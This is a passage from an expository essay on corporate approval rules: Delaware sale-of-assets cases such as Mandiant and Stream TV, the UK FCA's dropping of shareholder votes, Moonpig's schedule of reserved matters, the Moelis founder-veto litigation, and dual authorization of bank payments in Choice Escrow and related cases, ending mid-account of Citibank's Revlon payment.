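Altieri relied on FireEye products' share of Mandiant's revenue, which was 62 percent in 2019 and 57 percent in 2020. Those figures were close to the ones in two earlier cases in which courts had found a sale of substantially all assets. But the businesses sold in those cases made up 68 and 75 percent of the sellers' assets, and each was its owner's main or only real source of income. FireEye made up about 38 percent of Mandiant's assets, and Mandiant took in about $122 million in the quarter after the sale. The Delaware Court of Chancery also observed that Mandiant was a cybersecurity company both before and after the sale. It dismissed the suit without a trial.

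The result fits the statute's words, but parts of the reasoning are open to question. Mandiant's revenue of $122 million does not show that it was making a profit, and in *Hollinger* Strine had given weight to the profits of the remaining business. The 38 percent figure is also a market price divided by the book value of Mandiant's assets, and the two are not measured on the same basis. The defendants divided the price by the company's stock market value instead, which gave 23 percent. The court did not use that figure, partly because the web link the defendants had cited no longer worked.

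The qualitative part of the test is even harder to pin down. Weinstein, Banks and colleagues, in *What Constitutes a Sale of "All or Substantially All" of a Company's Assets*, point out that *Katz* and Mandiant could each have come out the other way. The judge in *Katz* could have said that Plant would make drums after the sale, as it had before. The judge in Mandiant could have said that the company gave up preventing attacks to focus on responding to them, a radical change of business. A judge who describes a business broadly enough will nearly always find that it has survived the sale.

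According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), courts look at the purpose stated in the company's charter and at the economic expectations of reasonable investors. Signal's charter did little to help Gimbel, though. The safest prediction, based on Strine's reading of the cases, is that a board can usually sell without a vote if it keeps a substantial and profitable business.

### What the vagueness costs

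If a board tries to sell half of its company without a shareholder vote, a shareholder may ask a court to stop the sale. But to hold a vote, the board must publish the terms and wait for a meeting. During the wait, the buyer may lose interest, and a large shareholder may demand something in return for support.

Courts have to rule quickly on challenges to a sale, because a completed sale is difficult to undo. Gimbel sued on December 24, 1973, and Burmah had a right to withdraw if litigation delayed the deal. Quillen heard the case on January 4 and ruled on January 10, apologizing for the length of an opinion he had not had time to edit. In *Hollinger*, Strine had six days to write an opinion of more than 80 pages, in which he admitted that the case law offers "less than ideal certainty".

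In a slower case, the court may rule too late for the decision to matter. The court took more than 18 months to dismiss Altieri's suit, and by then Google had owned Mandiant for eight months. Even if she had been right about the law, the court could hardly have ordered a meaningful vote.

The uncertainty also arises outside section 271. Weinstein and colleagues note that "substantially all" appears in loan agreements, in the rights of preferred stockholders and in contracts that set an investment bank's fee. A company can satisfy its shareholders and still have to argue with a lender about the phrase's meaning.

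A numerical rule would be easier to apply. The Model Business Corporation Act, which many other states follow, contains a safe harbor. Broadly, a company does not need a shareholder vote if it keeps a business with at least 25 percent of its total assets and at least 25 percent of either its revenue or its pre-tax income. Based on the figures in the table, all four companies would probably have qualified, including Plant Industries, which kept about half of its assets and more than half of its sales. The safe harbor would have prevented the litigation, but it would also have removed the only vote that shareholders won.

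Under both approaches, a board may be able to avoid a shareholder vote by splitting a large sale into smaller ones. Suppose it sells 40 percent of a company's assets, pays out the proceeds, and does the same twice more with what is left. The shareholders then have about 22 percent of the original business, though no single sale came near "essentially everything". Under *Gimbel*, a company that often sells businesses can also argue more strongly that such sales are ordinary for it. Quillen thought that shareholders have a chance to object when a company changes over many years, since they elect directors in the meantime. They have less chance to do so if all three sales take place within 18 months. Strine's explanation of *Katz* suggests that a court can add recent sales together, but the test doesn't specify how far back to look.

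Large companies once had a simpler way around the vote, which was to sell assets through subsidiaries. Hollinger International held the *Telegraph* through a chain of subsidiaries six levels deep, whose boards approved the sale in meetings of about five minutes each. Hollinger argued that it was not selling its own assets and so did not need its shareholders' approval. Strine did not have to rule on this, but he warned that accepting the argument would make section 271 "an illusory check" at most public companies, since they hold nearly everything through subsidiaries.

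Shukairy, by contrast, argues that courts should not require a vote by the parent company's shareholders unless the legislature clearly says so, because companies plan their deals around the words of the statute and directors' duties already protect investors. Delaware's legislature did provide clear language in section 271(c), which since 2005 has counted a wholly owned subsidiary's assets as the parent's own.

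### Stream TV and the insolvent company

Stream TV Networks developed technology for watching 3D pictures without special glasses. By early 2020 it still had no product, had defaulted on more than $50 million of secured debt, owed suppliers another $16 million and had missed payroll. Brothers Mathu and Raja Rajan controlled most of the votes.

*Stream TV Networks, Inc. v. SeeCubic, Inc.* (Laster, 2020) describes how the brothers brought in four outside directors at the creditors' urging. In May 2020, a committee of two of these directors agreed to transfer all of Stream's assets to SeeCubic, a new company controlled by the secured creditors, who would cancel Stream's debts to them in return. The other investors could exchange their Stream shares for SeeCubic shares at no cost. Nobody asked Stream's stockholders to vote. The brothers tried to get out of the agreement and, Laster found, probably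 backdated a document that removed the outside directors.

Laster upheld the agreement, although Stream had given up everything it owned. He reasoned that the common law had long let directors of an insolvent company transfer its assets to creditors without a vote, and that the legislature had not meant section 271 to end this. He also pointed to section 272, which allows a board to pledge all of the company's assets to a lender without a vote. The pledge would be worth much less if the lender needed the stockholders' approval to collect, because stockholders whose shares are already worthless have no reason to give it.

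This is a strong practical argument, and the deal was probably better for the minority investors than foreclosure, which would have left them with nothing. But the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in June 2022. Stream's charter required Class B stockholders' approval for a transfer of all its assets, and the Rajans controlled most of that stock. The court declined to read an unwritten exception for insolvent companies into the charter. It also concluded that section 271 and its predecessor had superseded any such exception in the common law. By then SeeCubic had held the assets for more than a year, and the lower court had to order their return.

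The Supreme Court's rule can give controlling shareholders a veto over a rescue even when their shares are worth nothing. But the exception had a serious weakness too, because directors would often have had to judge for themselves whether their company was "insolvent and failing", and a board that wanted to avoid a vote would have had a reason to say that it was. Stream clearly met that description, but many companies are short of cash for a few months and then recover.

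The legislature changed the law a year later. Since August 2023, a company has not needed a vote under section 271 when a secured lender enforces its right to pledged assets, or when the board agrees to give up pledged assets worth no more than the debt the lender cancels. A company's charter can still require a vote. The new exception depends on a pledge and on a comparison of the assets' value with the debt, which outsiders can check more easily than a board's opinion that the company is failing.

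### Britain drops a vote

UK listing rules used to set a numerical threshold for shareholder approval, which Delaware law lacks. A company with a premium listing, the stricter of the two main types, needed approval for any purchase or sale that reached 25 percent of its size on any of several tests. For example, a company with a stock market value of £4 billion had to send its shareholders a detailed circular, hold a meeting and win a majority of the votes cast before it could buy a business for £1 billion. Unlike section 271, the rule covered purchases as well as sales.

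On 29 July 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which writes the rules, removed this vote. A company must now announce a deal of that size and publish information about its terms and likely effects, but the board can go ahead without shareholder approval. The FCA also removed the vote on large deals with related parties, such as a major shareholder. Directors without a conflict of interest must approve those deals, and the company must get an adviser's confirmation that the terms are fair and reasonable.

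The FCA wanted to make London more attractive to growing companies. It argued that the vote put listed companies at a disadvantage when they bid against private equity firms or foreign rivals. A seller with two similar offers will tend to take the one that does not depend on a shareholders' meeting eight weeks away. The circular was also expensive. The FCA accepted that the new rules would allow more risk and expected investors to use the published information to judge companies for themselves.

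Pension funds and other large investors objected that information is a poor substitute for a veto. Shareholders who dislike a deal can sell their shares or vote against the directors at the next annual meeting, but neither step stops the deal, and a fund that tracks an index cannot easily sell. Supporters of the change replied that shareholders hardly ever voted a deal down, but that record is misleading on its own because a board that expects to lose a vote will usually change the terms or drop the deal before the meeting. In 2010 the insurer Prudential abandoned a $35.5 billion bid for its Asian rival AIA after its shareholders objected to the price.

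A shareholder vote does not guarantee a good decision. Shareholders in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) received a circular and could veto its part in the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, but 94.5 percent of the votes cast at their August 2007 meeting supported it. The British government had to rescue RBS 14 months later.

The FCA kept the shareholder vote on two kinds of decision. Shareholders must still approve a reverse takeover, in which a listed company buys a business at least as large as itself or one that fundamentally changes what it does. Prudential's bid would probably have qualified because of its size. A company that wants to leave the stock exchange normally needs 75 percent of the votes cast. Both decisions would leave shareholders with a very different investment from the one they bought, which is close to what Delaware judges look for in the qualitative part of the *Gimbel*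 test.

There is little good evidence yet on how the change has worked. New listings in London remained scarce for the first year, but interest rates and share prices also affect those numbers, and the FCA changed many other listing rules on the same day. It is also hard to count the bad deals that a vote would have prevented, because companies used to drop the weakest proposals before they reached a meeting. Companies can still make a large deal conditional on a vote, and investors who prefer the old rule can press their boards to do so.

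## Decisions that a board keeps from its managers

When the FCA removed the shareholder vote on large deals, it left those deals to company boards. But a board may meet only eight or ten times a year and cannot run the business between meetings, so it delegates that work to a chief executive, who passes much of it on to other managers. Many boards therefore keep a schedule of matters reserved for the board, which is a written list of the decisions they have not delegated. Managers need the board's approval for each proposal of a listed kind before they go ahead.

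### From the Code to the guidance

In 1992, the *Cadbury Report* recommended that British companies adopt a schedule of matters reserved for the board. Several large firms had published healthy accounts shortly before failing. The Cadbury Committee wanted directors to keep the direction and control of a company "firmly in their hands", and it saw the schedule as a safeguard against misjudgments and illegal practices. The schedule was to include at least material purchases and sales of assets, investments, capital projects, the limits on managers' authority, and policies on treasury and risk. Each board would decide what counted as material.

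British companies today have a weaker obligation to keep a schedule than some descriptions suggest. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes a governance code for listed companies. Companies should apply the Code's Principles, and either follow its more detailed Provisions or explain why they have not. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Matters reserved for the board* quotes a sentence from the Code that calls for a formal schedule, but the FRC dropped that sentence when it shortened the Code in 2018. The FRC explained that it had moved some procedural points, by then well established as good practice, into guidance.

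The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) instead calls for a clear division of responsibilities between the board's leadership and the executives who run the business. A company should also publish the responsibilities of its board, committees, chair and chief executive, or explain why it has not. The Code reserves a few small matters to the board, such as appointing and removing the company secretary, who looks after board procedure.

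The recommendation to keep a schedule of reserved matters now appears in the FRC's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024), which the FRC last updated in December 2026 and describes as not mandatory. A company without a schedule breaks no rule, but it might struggle to show a clear division of responsibilities unless it has something similar.

### Moonpig's schedule

Moonpig Group, a greeting card and gift company listed in London, publishes its *Schedule of Matters Reserved to the Board* (2026), which has 84 numbered clauses under twelve headings. Some clauses describe continuing duties, such as monitoring the company's culture, rather than particular decisions. The others use several kinds of trigger to determine when a decision must go to the board.

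| Trigger | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Contracts, capital projects, borrowing and major decisions in lawsuits above £12 million | Managers can divide a large commitment into smaller ones. |
| Share of the business | Closing an activity that brings in more than 5 percent of turnover | An activity can matter more than its turnover suggests. |
| Kind of act | Entering a new line of business or a new country; giving a lender a charge over assets | Small, harmless cases go to the board too. |
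| Circumstances | Deals with related parties; material spending outside the budget | Somebody has to notice the circumstance. |
| Likely effect | Any other decision likely to have a material impact (clause 12.11) | Managers have to judge their own decisions. |

The £12 million limit appears in seven clauses. It is easy to apply, but money is only a rough guide to importance. Another clause sets a much lower limit for non-audit work by the company's auditor, which the board must approve once the total passes £100,000 in a year. An auditor who earns a lot from other work for a company may hesitate to criticize its accounts.

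The 5 percent test scales with the company's turnover. If turnover were £350 million, the test would cover the closure of any activity that brought in more than £17.5 million. Anyone can calculate this from the last audited accounts, whereas Delaware judges have had to weigh competing valuations to decide how much of a company was for sale. Turnover can understate a unit's importance, though, because a small unit might run the software that all the others depend on. The definition of "material" activities includes those above 5 percent but is not limited to them, so the board can treat a smaller one as material too.

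Some acts need board approval whatever their size. One is creating a charge, which gives a lender a claim on particular property if the company does not pay. A charge over a £50,000 machine needs approval, while an ordinary supply contract for £5 million usually does not. A charge may cost nothing when it is created and still determine who gets the property years later, as may a change of beneficiary under a power of attorney.

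Clause 12.11 is a catch-all that sends a proposal to the board if no other clause mentions it but it could seriously affect the company in any way. Suppose a marketing manager wants to sell customers' addresses and their relatives' birthdays to an advertiser for £300,000. The clause would cover the sale because it could ruin the company's reputation, even though the price is far below £12 million and the drafters may never have thought of such a deal. However, the manager has to recognize the danger before referring the proposal, and a manager who did might well have dropped the idea already. The clause is probably more useful afterwards, when the board wants to hold somebody responsible.

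When a proposal reaches the board, the directors still depend on the papers they are given. The FRC makes the chief executive responsible for supplying accurate, timely and clear information and for explaining any disagreement among senior managers before a final decision. For significant decisions, it suggests that the papers describe how managers developed and challenged the proposal, and it suggests extra safeguards such as an independent report or a devil's advocate. It lists bringing matters to the board "for sign-off rather than debate" as one cause of poor decisions. A board with 84 clauses to work through and ten meetings a year could easily fall into that habit.

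### An £11 million contract and a £3 million one

Managers may be tempted to get around a £12 million limit by signing two contracts for £7 million each. Clause 7.2 therefore applies the limit to the combined value of "a series of related commitments or arrangements". It counts money coming in as well as going out, and covers any arrangement that could exceed the limit, even if nobody expects it to.

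Suppose Moonpig's operations director agrees in March to pay a firm £11 million over three years to pack and post gifts. In June she wants to pay the same firm another £3 million to handle the Christmas rush. Each contract is below £12 million, so neither would need the board's approval on its own. But the two are almost certainly related, and together they come to £14 million, so the June contract has to go to the board.

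Whether she should also have taken the March contract to the board depends on what she knew at the time. If she already planned the second contract, the series could exceed £12 million from the start, and she should have taken the whole plan to the board before signing anything. If the need for extra capacity arose only in May, she was entitled to sign the first contract herself. In that case, the board can still refuse the £3 million, but the company has already committed the £11 million, and a refusal may leave customers without their presents at Christmas.

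Clause 7.2 is stricter than the annual limit on gifts under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* because the Moonpig total never resets, whereas an agent under the Act can make one gift on December 31 and another the next day. But the schedule does not define "related", so it is unclear whether two packing contracts signed five years apart would count as a series. Managers have to make the initial decision. Someone in the finance department also has to keep a running total by supplier and project, because otherwise managers would have to rely on memory to apply the rule.

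The separate limits on borrowing and capital projects do not repeat the wording about a series. If Moonpig borrowed £7 million from each of two banks to pay for one warehouse, clause 7.2 would probably cover the loans. That would be harder to argue if the loans paid for unrelated things.

The schedule sets no penalty for a manager who signs without approval. The packing firm could probably still enforce the June contract by relying on the operations director's apparent authority. That would be harder for a supplier who had read the published schedule.

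### Who can change the limits

A limit does little to restrain a manager who can change it. If a chief executive has general authority to set internal policies, she could raise her own limit from £12 million to £50 million on Monday and sign a £40 million contract on Tuesday without exceeding her authority.

Moonpig's board prevents this with two clauses. Clause 3.11 reserves the limits on what the chief executive, the chief financial officer and other managers may approve, and clause 12.8 reserves amendments to the schedule itself. The Cadbury Committee had already included "authority levels" in its minimum list. The board of Shepherd Neame, a brewer and pub company, also keeps control of its own schedule.

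These clauses restrain managers but do little to protect shareholders from the board, which can rewrite the schedule without a shareholder vote. Executives also sit on British boards, so a chief executive may vote on the limits to her own authority, which makes the choice of other directors important. The Code recommends that at least half the board, excluding the chair, be independent non-executive directors, though the board itself judges who counts as independent.

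Clause 12.7 addresses another way around the limits by allowing only the board to grant a power of attorney for acts outside the ordinary course of business. A manager may still authorize a customs agent to file import forms, but not an outside broker to sell one of the company's brands. Although she cannot in principle pass on authority she does not have, a buyer who sees a formal document in the company's name may reasonably rely on it, and the company might then have to honor a sale that its board never considered.

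### How the list ages

Moonpig reviews its schedule every June, and the version history records what changed. In February 2024 the company raised the main limit from £10 million to £12 million to match a revised policy on delegated authority. UK consumer prices had risen by about a fifth since the first version in January 2021, so the increase roughly preserved the limit's real value. If the limit had stayed at £10 million, more ordinary contracts would gradually have gone to the board as prices rose.

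Legal terms also go out of date. Clause 7.1 reserves any "class 1 transaction", as defined in the UK Listing Rules. The FCA used that name for the 25 percent deals that once needed a shareholder vote, but since July 2024 it has called a deal of that size a "significant transaction". So the clause now refers to a definition that no longer exists. Clause 11.1 reserves a "significant transactions policy", but clause 7.1 still used the old term after the reviews of June 2025 and June 2026.

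The outdated term is unlikely to let a large deal go ahead without board approval, because a deal worth a quarter of Moonpig would be far above the £12 million threshold in another clause. The June 2026 version also gives the date of board approval as 24 June 2025. Its history mentions only "minor clerical updates", so probably nobody thought to change the date, but clause 12.8 makes no exception for clerical amendments.

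### What Delaware reserves to the full board

British boards mostly write their own lists, while Delaware's General Corporation Law contains a short one. A board may delegate much to officers and to committees of directors, but section 141(c) limits what a committee may do. At companies formed since July 1996, a committee cannot adopt, amend or repeal bylaws (the company's internal rules). It also cannot approve, or recommend to stockholders, anything on which the statute requires a stockholder vote, except the election or removal of directors. The list is somewhat longer for older companies unless their boards opt for the newer one.

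A committee of three directors can spend months negotiating a merger, but the full board has to approve the agreement before it goes to the stockholders. Without this rule, a chief executive with two allies on a committee could commit the board to a sale that most directors opposed. In Britain, the FRC similarly says that a board may use committees for advice on pay, audit or appointments but keeps responsibility for material decisions.

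Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, so neither an AI system nor another company can be a director. An AI system also cannot sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, because only directors can. It can still analyze a proposal and recommend how to vote, and a director who always followed its recommendation would not violate section 141(b). A stockholder who objected would have to argue that the director had not considered the matter carefully enough.

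### A board that needed its founder's permission

Managers at Moonpig ask the board for approval, but at the investment bank Moelis & Company the board had to ask Ken Moelis, the bank's founder. According to *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), Moelis started the bank in 2007 and sold shares to the public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him and three entities he controlled. The agreement barred the board from taking eighteen kinds of action without his prior approval. The restriction would last as long as he met certain conditions, which included keeping about 4.5 million shares and a stake of at least 5 percent.

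Many of the eighteen items resemble matters that Moonpig's managers take to their board, but here the board itself needed approval from a single stockholder, who was also its chairman and the company's chief executive. It needed that approval to borrow more than $20 million, adopt the annual budget, enter a new line of business that required a large investment, settle an important lawsuit, rename the company or change its financial year. The drafters applied the borrowing limit to "a series of related transactions" so that the board could not avoid it by splitting a loan.

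The agreement also let Moelis choose candidates for a majority of the board's seats and a proportionate share of the seats on every committee. At first these rights added little, because he controlled 96.8 percent of the votes and could have replaced any director who defied him. By the time of the ruling he had sold many of his shares. He had 40.4 percent of the votes and about 6.5 percent of the equity, with a right to acquire more that would have brought him to 11.5 percent. His approval rights had not narrowed, but he would now bear a much smaller part of any loss. By Fama and Jensen's argument, the other investors have reason to worry about that combination.

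A pension fund for firefighters in West Palm Beach, Florida, which had owned shares since November 2014, sued in March 2023. The fund relied on section 141(a), which puts the board in charge unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The company replied that every contract limits what a board can do. For example, a firm that promises to buy from only one supplier cannot buy from another, and a lender may treat the payment of a dividend as a default. The company argued that if those contracts were lawful, this one was too.

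Laster compared this to the puzzle of how many grains of wheat make a heap. People can recognize a heap without knowing which grain made it one, and judges can likewise tell an ordinary commercial contract from an arrangement for governing a company. The arrangement in this case was plainly about governance, because the company had made it with its founder just before the share sale, it was not tied to a loan or purchase, and the board could not end it.

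Laster then applied the test from the 1956 case *Abercrombie v. Davies*. In that case, six stockholders had agreed that the eight directors they chose would vote as a block, following the decision of any seven of them or, if seven could not agree, of an arbitrator. The court had refused to enforce agreements that remove "in a very substantial way" the directors' duty to use their own judgment. Laster held that the eighteen approval rights, taken together, did this. He did not decide whether a shorter list would have been lawful. He also struck down several rules on board seats and committees, but Moelis could still propose candidates.

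The company had argued that the directors remained free to exercise their powers because Moelis held only vetoes. Laster answered that directors in this position resemble managers, who propose options for somebody else to approve. He quoted an earlier remark that "the power to review is the power to decide". The remark is too broad as a general rule, since Moelis could not use a veto to make the board borrow money, and a vote on mergers does not turn shareholders into managers. But it fits a list of vetoes this long, because someone who can refuse the budget, the senior appointments and every large loan can usually get other things in return for saying yes.

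Laster also acknowledged that Moelis could have obtained most of these rights lawfully by putting them in the company's charter. Even in 2024, the board could have granted many of them by issuing him a single "golden share" with special voting rights. Laster conceded that some people might find it bizarre that the law forbids one method and allows another. A vote on charter changes normally protects stockholders, but this board could have issued the golden share without one, and Moelis had disclosed his agreement before the public bought any shares.

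### A new statute and a late reversal

The ruling alarmed many corporate lawyers. Neff, Gerber and colleagues write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* that it cast doubt on thousands of agreements that gave founders, private equity firms and other influential investors control over some board decisions. The legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the corporation law. The section's main effect, according to Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026), is that a company may now sign a contract that requires a stockholder's approval for its actions, as long as the same term would be lawful in its charter.

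Critics of the new section objected that directors could now give up the board's powers without asking the other stockholders. Supporters answered that such agreements were long-established market practice. Shobe, Shobe and Clayton (2025), in *Moelis and Private Equity in the Public Market*, call the dispute a "corporate law civil war" and describe how opponents of the ruling used this claim to justify the legislation. Even if the claim is true, a common practice can still be bad for stockholders who have no such agreement. A better defense is that investors could read the Moelis agreement before buying shares and offer less for them if they disliked it.

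Section 122(18) took effect on August 1, 2024. Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision* notes that the section also covers older agreements, except in lawsuits that were already pending or finished. The Moelis case was pending, so it continued under the old law.

On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's decision. DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) explains that the court did not rule on whether the agreement violated section 141(a). The court held that any such violation would make the agreement voidable, not void, because the company could lawfully have achieved the same thing by other means. The justices relied here on Laster's observation about the charter.

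The defense of laches can defeat a challenge to a voidable agreement if the challenger sues unreasonably late and the delay disadvantages the other side. The fund had known about the agreement from the beginning but sued almost nine years after the company signed it. The court used the three-year time limit for similar legal claims as its guide. Laster had treated the agreement as a continuing wrong, which a stockholder could challenge at any time. The Supreme Court held that the only alleged wrong was the signing in 2014 and that everything since was a consequence of it. It also canceled a $6 million award to the fund's lawyers.

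Bloomberg Government's *Moelis Founder's Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026) accurately sums up the practical result, but the timing rule is hard on stockholders. Moelis held a majority of the votes until February 2021, so for almost seven years he could have got his way without the agreement. The three-year limit for suing had long since passed when his approval rights began to matter, so a stockholder who wanted to challenge the agreement as a whole would have had to sue while it made almost no difference.

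The court left open challenges to particular uses of the agreement, and the time limit for each challenge runs from the act in question. If Moelis blocked a loan in 2027 that the other directors thought the company needed, a stockholder could still sue. But section 122(18) would apply to the new case, so the stockholder would probably have to show that Moelis had breached his duties to the company by blocking the loan.

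## Two-person approval of bank payments

After a board approves a large contract, the finance department still has to pay the invoices. A clerk who can send money alone could send it to herself or add a zero by mistake. Many organizations guard against this with dual authorization, a rule that one person enters a payment and another must release it. Each payment therefore needs fresh consent, as a large contract does, but the consent comes from a colleague instead of the board and may take less than a minute.

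### One person enters, another releases

BancorpSouth, a US bank, offered its business customers a version called "dual control". Wollman (2014), in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, an opinion of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, describes how it worked. Suppose a company owes a supplier $30,000:

1. A bookkeeper logs in to the bank's website with her own user name and password and enters the amount and the supplier's account number.
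2. The system holds the order in a queue of pending payments instead of sending it to the bank.
3. Her manager logs in with a different user name and password, opens the queue and checks the order, ideally against the invoice.
4. If the manager approves the order, it goes to the bank, which pays the supplier. Otherwise the money stays in the account.

The bookkeeper cannot release a payment she entered. The manager may also be able to enter payments, but someone else must then release them. In Fama and Jensen's terms, one employee initiates the payment and another ratifies it.

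| Risk | Effect of a second approval |
|---|---|
| One employee tries to steal | She has to find an accomplice or deceive the approver. |
| A criminal steals one employee's password | The order waits in the queue, where it may also alert the company. |
| Somebody types the wrong amount or account | The approver can catch the slip by comparing the order with the invoice. |
| Two employees steal together | None. |
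| Both employees make the same mistake, such as believing a forged invoice | Little or none, because they will agree with each other. |

The rule protects against a stolen password even when the manager is on vacation, because no money moves until a second person approves the payment. It catches mistakes only if the manager reads the payment order. A manager who approves everything in the queue will miss them and may also release a thief's payment.

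The protection also depends on how the company sets up the system. If only payments above $50,000 need a second person, a thief with one password can send nine payments of $49,000 and take $441,000. Applying the limit to the day's total prevents this kind of splitting within a day, but the thief can still take up to $50,000 the next day. An employee who can create new users can add a fictitious one and use it to approve her own payments, much as a chief executive who controls her own spending limit can raise it.

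### Who bears the loss

Criminals sometimes get money out anyway, and the bank and its customer may then dispute who should bear the loss. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states enact, determines who bears it for wire transfers by businesses. A separate federal law covers electronic payments by consumers.

Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-204*, a bank that sends money on an unauthorized order must generally refund it with interest. A customer who is slow to report the payment can lose the interest but not the refund, and the bank cannot use a contract to avoid the duty to refund.

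The bank owes no refund if the customer authorized the order or is bound by it under agency law, for instance because an employee had apparent authority. But agency law rarely helps with electronic orders because the bank sees only a message on a screen and cannot tell who sent it, according to the drafters' official comments, which appear in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995). The drafters therefore let the bank rely on a test of the message rather than the sender's authority.

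Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), an order that nobody at the company authorized still counts as the company's own when four conditions hold:

- The bank and the customer have agreed on a security procedure for checking that orders are genuine.
- The procedure is commercially reasonable.
- The bank proves that it accepted the order in good faith and followed the procedure.
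- The bank also proves that it obeyed the customer's own restrictions, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount or to anyone who is not on a list.

A judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and the practice of similar banks and customers. The procedure does not have to be the best available, and the drafters expected less of a small country bank than of a large one in a financial center.

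Some customers find the recommended procedure too slow or too expensive. Suppose a customer refuses a procedure that would have been reasonable for it and agrees in writing to be bound by orders that pass a weaker one. The law then treats the weaker procedure as reasonable too. (In New York, any record of the agreement has been enough since June 2026.)

Under the New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, a customer can still recover the money, but only if it proves that the thief was not someone it had trusted with payments and had not obtained a password or other access from a source it controlled. Fault is irrelevant, so a company pays even when a careful employee opens a convincing email and lets in a virus. The bank pays if thieves break into its computers and steal the company's password.

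The drafters made banks responsible for offering good procedures because banks generally decide which ones are available and can best judge how well they work. Customers must supervise their staff and protect their passwords. This division is sensible, but a small business that signs away a safeguard may understand the danger much less than its bank does.

### Choice Escrow's two refusals

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money during real estate sales and wired it to the sellers at closing. In 2009 it opened an account for this purpose at BancorpSouth, which offered four safeguards:

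- **Passwords.** Every user needed a separate user name and password.
- **Device checks.** Software recorded the internet address and settings of each employee's computer. Anyone who logged in from an unfamiliar computer had to answer security questions.
- **A daily limit.** The customer could cap the total that it wired in a day. Choice declined this.
- **Dual control.** Choice declined this as well, and signed a waiver that acknowledged the risk.

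Two employees could therefore each send wires alone. With a daily limit of $10,000, stealing $440,000 would have taken 44 days, but the limit would also have blocked many of Choice's own payments, which were as large as a few hundred thousand dollars.

In November 2009, one of Choice's underwriters warned it about criminals who used viruses to steal passwords and wire money abroad. Jim Payne, Choice's director of business development, forwarded the warning to BancorpSouth and asked whether the bank could limit foreign wires. Ashley Kester of BancorpSouth replied that it could not stop only foreign wires and that "the solution is dual control". She explained that a hacker with one user's information could not then send money, and asked whether Choice would like to add dual control now.

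Payne declined again. He wrote that his colleague Paige Payne was often in the office by herself, and "that would be really tough unless we all shared pass words". Sharing passwords would have been worse in one respect, because the bank's records would have shown two approvals when one person had given both.

Later, a Choice employee let in such a virus. It gave a criminal the employee's password and let the criminal imitate the employee's computer, which defeated the device check too. On March 17, 2010, the criminal ordered a transfer of $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. BancorpSouth sent it, and nobody could recover the money.

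Choice sued BancorpSouth and lost in the trial court, then lost again on appeal in June 2014. It argued that a reasonable bank would have had a person review each order for anything odd. The criminal had described the payment as an invoice for equipment, which a company that handles money for house sales rarely needs to buy. Wollman answered that Article 4A does not require such a review and that the bank could not be expected to remember what each of its roughly 400,000 checking customers did. Choice had also made at least one larger payment.

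The facts did not support Choice's further claim that it had too few people for dual control. Paige Payne was not one of the two authorized users, so when she was alone in the office nobody could send a wire, with or without dual control. The two authorized users were full-time employees and were normally both at work. One could have entered a payment in the morning and the other approved it in the afternoon, since a company that arranges closings usually knows in advance when it has to pay. Choice could also have authorized a third employee.

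Wollman concluded that the bank had offered reasonable security, acted in good faith and followed Choice's instructions, since Payne had asked about foreign wires but never told the bank to stop them. The loss therefore fell on Choice. The court also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees, which the trial judge had dismissed.

### The price of saying no

Article 4A allowed Choice to send wires with only one person's approval, but Choice then bore the risk of paying for any fraud that one stolen password made possible. A Delaware board that wants to sell the whole company, however, cannot replace the shareholders' vote with a promise to cover their losses.

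Dual control would have made theft much less likely. But if a criminal had stolen both employees' passwords, Choice would probably still have had to bear the loss, because the order would have passed a reasonable procedure. The offer also mattered to BancorpSouth. Wollman thought that passwords and device checks alone might have been inadequate by 2010, so without the offer the bank might have had to refund the $440,000. The rule gives a bank a strong reason to offer dual control and file the customer's waiver, but less reason to require dual control.

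This is defensible when a business risks its own money and knows what it is refusing. But Choice was mostly holding other people's money, and Article 4A gave the buyers and sellers no say in whether one employee or two had to approve payments from the account.

Wollman was also a little optimistic about dual control. He reasoned that only one in every few thousand people who receive a malicious email will click on it, so two employees of the same company are very unlikely to fall for the same scam. But colleagues in a small office share a network and forward each other's emails, so their risks are linked. If each has a one in 3,000 chance of clicking and the two act independently, the chance that both will click is one in nine million. If the second employee instead has a one in ten chance of infection once the first has clicked, the combined chance is one in 30,000. That is a tenth of the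 risk of relying on one person, but 300 times the risk if the two acted independently.

A bank can lose under the same rules. In the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), a bank's security system flagged several payments from a construction company's account as unusually high-risk because their timing, value and location did not fit its usual pattern. Nobody at the bank had the job of acting on these warnings, and the bank let the payments through without telling the company. It later blocked or recovered $243,406.83, which left the company $345,444.43 short. The court held that the bank's procedures were not commercially reasonable but left open what the customer should have done. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the bank settled for the whole loss plus interest before the trial court could decide that question.

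### Citibank's three approvals

In both of these frauds, an outsider pretended to be the customer. When Citibank paid the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, on August 11, 2020, no outsider took part, and everyone who approved the payment was entitled to do so.

The Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) describes what happened, largely in the words of the trial judge, Jesse Furman. In 2016 Revlon had borrowed $1.8 billion, due in September 2023. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020 a few of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a newer one. Revlon had to pay those lenders the interest they had earned so far, and for convenience it decided to pay all the lenders their interest, about $7.8 million in total.

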